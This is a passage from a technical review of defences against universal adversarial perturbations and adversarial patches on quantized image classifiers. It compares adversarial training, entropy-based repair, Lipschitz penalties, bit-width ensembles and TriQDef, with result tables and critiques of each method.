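One step per batch is enough because δ carries over to the next batch, and on CIFAR-10 the training runs for 80,000 steps. This doubles the cost of ordinary training. A cheaper version computes the slopes for the weights and for δ in the same backward pass, so it costs almost nothing extra. Here are the results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, where the attacker computes a new UAP on each trained network:

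| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a UAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-input, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The UAP lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point, but PGD training reduces clean accuracy by eight points and takes about four times as much computation as universal training. Universal training reduces clean accuracy by less than two points, but it offers much less protection against per-input attacks. A 20-step PGD attack reduced the universally trained network's accuracy to 17.2%.

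The method also works on ImageNet with ε = 10, where it raised AlexNet's accuracy under a UAP from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. For ResNet-101, accuracy under a UAP rose from 7.2% to 74.4%. These figures aren't guarantees, and Xu and Singh could certify almost none of the images for a network trained this way.

Shafahi and colleagues report these results for full-precision networks and don't test quantized ones. The training could be less effective on a low-bit network, because the defender has to compute δ with the same substitute gradient as an attacker. If that gradient is misleading, the network learns to resist a weak pattern. Shafahi and colleagues note that training against an adversary that does nothing is just ordinary training. A defender could avoid this by also training on UAPs from full-precision or pruned networks, which did the most damage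 to the quantized networks that Matachana and colleagues tested.

### Repairing a finished network

A manufacturer that downloads a trained network may not want to train it again from the start. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, propose a short repair based on how evenly a layer's activations are spread. They apply the softmax function to the activations, which gives each unit k a share pₖ, and compute the entropy

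H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

For four units with equal shares, the entropy H is 1.39. If one unit has a share of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, H is 0.17. UAPs lower the entropy in the late layers of a network, which suggests that a few strong features determine the answer. In a ResNet-50, the average entropy near the end of the network was 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for images with a UAP.

The repair needs at most 5% of the training images. The defender alters each image with several gradient steps, within the budget, to lower the entropy, then trains the network to classify both the original and the altered image correctly. The defender doesn't need a UAP or a guess at the attacker's target class.

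Across seven networks, the repair reduced the average targeted success rate from 79.4% to 2.8%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and took 19 minutes of computing time. But Sun and colleagues had computed those UAPs before the repair, so the 2.8% measures how well old patterns transfer to a changed network. When they computed new patterns on six repaired networks, the success rate averaged 23.6%, and accuracy was 48.6%, compared with about 79% on clean images. The highest success rate was 40.9%, on ShuffleNetV2, an architecture designed for phones.

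"Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Quantized Neural Networks" also tests an attacker who knows about the entropy and tries to keep it high. That attack fails on the repaired networks, but again the patterns come from the original ones. An attacker who computes a high-entropy pattern on the repaired network might do better.

TRADES, a form of adversarial training, reached 81.6% adversarial accuracy in the paper's comparison but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. That drop would leave the six networks averaging only about 70% on clean images, so the 81.6% probably comes from a different selection of networks.

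Sun and colleagues report no tests on quantized networks either, and the method may need changes to work on them. DoReFa-Net keeps activations between 0 and 1, so after the softmax one unit's share can be at most e (about 2.7) times another's. The entropy therefore stays within about 0.12 of its maximum, whereas the UAPs lowered it by 1.5 in the ResNet-50. A defender would have to rescale the activations before computing the entropy.

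### Rounding a robust network

A robust network may not survive being rounded. Song, Fallon and Li (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, trained networks in three ways and then rounded their weights to 3 bits, leaving the activations at full precision. One of the three, feedback learning, measures how close a trained network's decision boundaries are to the images and retrains it to widen the gap. All the attacks are per-input:

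| Images and training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3-bit | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 99.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.4% | 42.7% | 97.8% | 33.8% |
| MNIST, feedback learning | 99.2% | 99.0% | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.0% | 47.9% | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.3% | 19.8% | 66.8% | 17.9% |
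| CIFAR-10, feedback learning | 93.8% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

The adversarially trained networks' accuracy collapses, but most of the loss occurs on clean images. On MNIST, rounding lowers accuracy by 56 points before any attack, and PGD lowers it by another nine. A manufacturer would notice the loss on clean images in an ordinary accuracy test.

The result also depends on how the network is rounded. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network loses half its accuracy at 3 bits, but Matachana and colleagues trained a 3-bit network with 92.6% accuracy. Li and colleagues' robust networks stayed robust at 4 to 8 bits, whether they were rounded after training or during further adversarial training. But Song and colleagues report, without giving figures, that combining adversarial training with quantization-aware training did even worse than adversarial training alone.

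Song and colleagues explain the collapse by splitting the change in a layer's output into three parts. If rounding changes the weights W by ΔW and the attack changes the input x by Δx, the output changes by

WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx.

The first part comes from the attack and the second from rounding. The paper drops the third part because it is small, but it is the only part in which rounding and the attack affect each other. The paper then measures the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch an input. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, this factor was above 2 after adversarial training and lower after the other two kinds of training. This is weak evidence, because the factor also depends on the overall size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights and quantization levels in the last layer by ten would also multiply the factor by ten, without changing the network's predictions.

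Their own defence combines feedback learning with a logarithmic curve applied to the weights of the last layers after training. On the 3-bit CIFAR-10 network, the curve raised accuracy under PGD from 5.9% to 86.9%, but accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose only from 21.3% to 23.1%. They describe the curve as gradient masking. It turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23, so it probably makes the logits much larger and saturates the softmax. In that case, an attacker could undo most of the gain by scaling the logits down, as Gupta and Ajanthan did with binary networks.

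### Limiting how much each layer stretches a change

Defensive Quantization, the method of Lin and colleagues, aims at the error amplification they found in networks with rounded activations. If no layer stretches a perturbation, the perturbation should stay small enough for rounding to remove it. The most that a layer can stretch a change is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which takes too long to compute at every training step. Lin and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss that pulls all the singular values towards 1:

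loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, a layer that doubles one input and halves another has

W = diag(2, 0.5), WᵀW − I = diag(3, −0.75),

so its penalty term is 9 + 0.56 = 9.56. A layer that only rotates its input has a penalty of zero. The doubling contributes far more than the halving, so training concentrates on the directions that a layer stretches most.

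With 3 × 3 windows, a convolutional layer could stretch a change by a factor of up to three even when its penalty is zero. This is because Lin and colleagues treat the layer's filters as one flat matrix, although each pixel appears in up to nine windows. The penalty also leaves out batch normalization, a step after each convolution that rescales the signal.

In practice it still had a large effect. This is the accuracy of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under a one-step per-input attack with ε = 8, for three strengths of the penalty:

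| β | Full precision | 1-bit | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 5-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0003 | 41.8% | 43.2% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| 0.0006 | 45.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 43.8% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
| 0.001 | 49.1% | 51.3% | 50.4% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 51.8% |

Without the penalty, the full-precision network had 39.3% and the 1-bit network had 9.0%. The penalty also raised the 1-bit network's clean accuracy from 42.0% to more than 95% by keeping activations within the range the quantizer can represent.

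Most of the gain in robustness comes from the penalty, although Lin and colleagues conclude that quantization itself becomes a defence. At β = 0.001, the penalty adds 9.8 points at full precision, and quantization then adds at most 2.7. With the weakest penalty, four of the five quantized networks do slightly worse than the full-precision one.

The protection nearly disappears under a stronger attack. With ten steps of PGD at ε = 8, a 1-bit network with the penalty kept 4% accuracy, compared with 1% for an ordinary full-precision network. Against perturbations made on another network, it was less accurate than the ordinary network, at 50% compared with 64%. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' statement that their method consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks. The penalty did help when combined with adversarial training on PGD images, raising accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%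 and clean accuracy by about one point.

Song and colleagues tried to replicate Defensive Quantization and got worse results than Lin and colleagues had reported. They also found that the penalty required too much computation for deep and wide networks.

Lin and colleagues didn't test UAPs, but a limit on how much a network stretches input changes applies to any perturbation. A UAP at the full budget of 10/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 2.17. If a full-precision network never stretched a change between its input and its logits, this UAP could reduce the lead of one logit over another by at most √2 × 2.17, or about 3.1. It couldn't change the prediction for any image whose top logit led by more than that. The penalty only pushes a network toward this limit, and the calculation leaves out the jumps added by rounding the activations.

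### Several bit-widths in one system

Perturbations often lose some of their effect when transferred between networks of different bit-widths, so a defender could run several versions of a network and compare their predictions. Bernhard and colleagues combine a full-precision network with versions that have 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-bit weights and activations. The system gives a prediction only if at least four of the five networks agree on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN. The defense relies on clean images causing less disagreement than adversarial ones. Of the FGSM images that fooled the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network, only 37% also fooled the other four.

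They then used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make per-input perturbations on the full-precision network. The system either answered correctly or refused to answer on 60% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than 80% of the attacked SVHN images.

Refusing to answer also lowers accuracy on clean images. The system gives no answer for 13% of clean CIFAR-10 images and classifies 90% of the rest correctly, so it gets about 78% of all clean images right, compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone. An attacker who only wants to stop a camera from recognizing anything would also succeed whenever the system refused to answer.

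The ensemble is also poorly suited to small devices. Its five versions need 32 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 42 bits for each weight of the original network, compared with 32 for the full-precision network alone.

Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is useless if the attacker knows how the system works. Such an attacker can add up the losses of all five networks and follow the gradient of the sum. Computing a UAP already involves summing over images, so the attacker would only need to sum over the networks too. A targeted UAP would work best, because it pushes all five networks to agree on the same wrong answer.

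An earlier defense shows that this is a practical concern. *EMPIR* (Sen, Ravindran and Raghunathan, 2020) proposed combining full-precision and low-precision networks in an ensemble. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated it with an attack adapted to the ensemble.

Another defence, Double-Win Quant, trains one network for several bit-widths and chooses among them at random while it runs, so the attacker can't know which precision will process an image. Guesmi and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against LAVAN patches, and it made no useful difference. The patches succeeded 76.4% of the time at 2 bits, compared with 73.1% on an undefended network.

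### A different version on each device

Matachana and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compress the same network in different ways for different devices, so that no single UAP works on all of them. Suppose there are four versions, each on a quarter of the devices, and a UAP fools the version it was made on 77% of the time and the others 30% of the time. A single UAP then fools the average device on about 42% of images, compared with 77% if all devices ran the same version. But an attacker who makes a UAP for each version can still fool every device on 77% of images.

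An attacker can compute three more patterns in minutes, but getting hold of a device with each version and finding out which version a particular victim has are harder. Varying the versions therefore helps most against an attacker who wants to fool many unknown devices at once. It does not protect a device whose version the attacker has already copied.

Networks with different bit-widths may not differ enough to prevent transfer, since one UAP from a pruned network worked well on all three of Matachana and colleagues' quantized CIFAR-10 networks. In their experiments, soft filter pruning limited transfer most clearly. This method repeatedly sets the weakest filters to zero during training but lets them recover if they turn out to be useful. UAPs made on such a network were only about half as harmful to the full-precision network as UAPs made on the full-precision network itself. However,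 this pruning reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.0% to 79.5%.

On SVHN, accuracy fell by less than half a point. Attacks transferred least there when the researchers also blended pairs of training images or blanked out part of each image. These changes probably made the network rely on different features. A manufacturer who wants versions that don't share weaknesses may therefore do better to vary the training than the number of bits.

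### Training bit-widths to differ

TriQDef, the patch defence of Guesmi and colleagues, tries to create such differences on purpose. It trains one set of weights to work at 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits, starting with the higher precisions and adding the lower ones later because very coarse networks are unstable at first. Half the images in each batch carry a patch from a pool made on the full-precision network. The loss has four parts:

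loss = clean loss + patched loss + 0.8 × feature similarity + 0.5 × gradient similarity.

The two similarity terms compare each pair of bit-widths on the patched images. They are large if the feature maps or gradients have edges in the same places or a similar texture. Training therefore pushes the versions to process a patch differently, although they share weights. The device runs only one version, so the defence adds no computation after training. Training takes about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary quantization-aware training.

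Here are the results for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. "New patches" differ from the training patches in size, position or the bit-width they were made at:

| | Full precision | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 89.4% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| Clean accuracy, TriQDef | 89.4% | 83.3% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| LAVAN success, ordinary training on patches | 51.4% | 46.7% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
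| LAVAN success, TriQDef | 32.4% | 30.2% | 28.4% | 26.2% |
| New patches, ordinary training on patches | 77.2% | 73.7% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| New patches, TriQDef | 35.6% | 33.3% | 29.1% | 27.3% |

At 2 bits, TriQDef reduces LAVAN's success rate from 73.1% without a defence to 26.2%, and lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points. It also protects against new patches much better than ordinary training on patches does. On ImageNet, the success rate at 2 bits was 28.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

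The penalties' own contribution is less clear. Without the feature penalty, the success rate at 2 bits rises to 55.9%, compared with 39.7% for ordinary training on patches, so the gradient penalty alone seems to do harm, at least against familiar patches. The clean accuracy is also uncertain. In a test of different settings, Guesmi and colleagues give 72.5% for the 2-bit CIFAR-10 network instead of 75.8%, but all four clean accuracies in that test match their ImageNet results, so they may have mixed up the two datasets.

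TriQDef also did well against PatchAttack, which adapts its patches to the target without seeing the weights. PatchAttack's success rate was 20.7% at 2 bits and 43.2% at full precision. Guesmi and colleagues describe a way to generate patches during training to counter adaptive attackers, but they don't report separate results for an attacker who knows the defence and optimizes a patch on the defended network. That attacker would be the hardest test for TriQDef, because a patch made on a stolen 2-bit network doesn't need to transfer from another bit-width.
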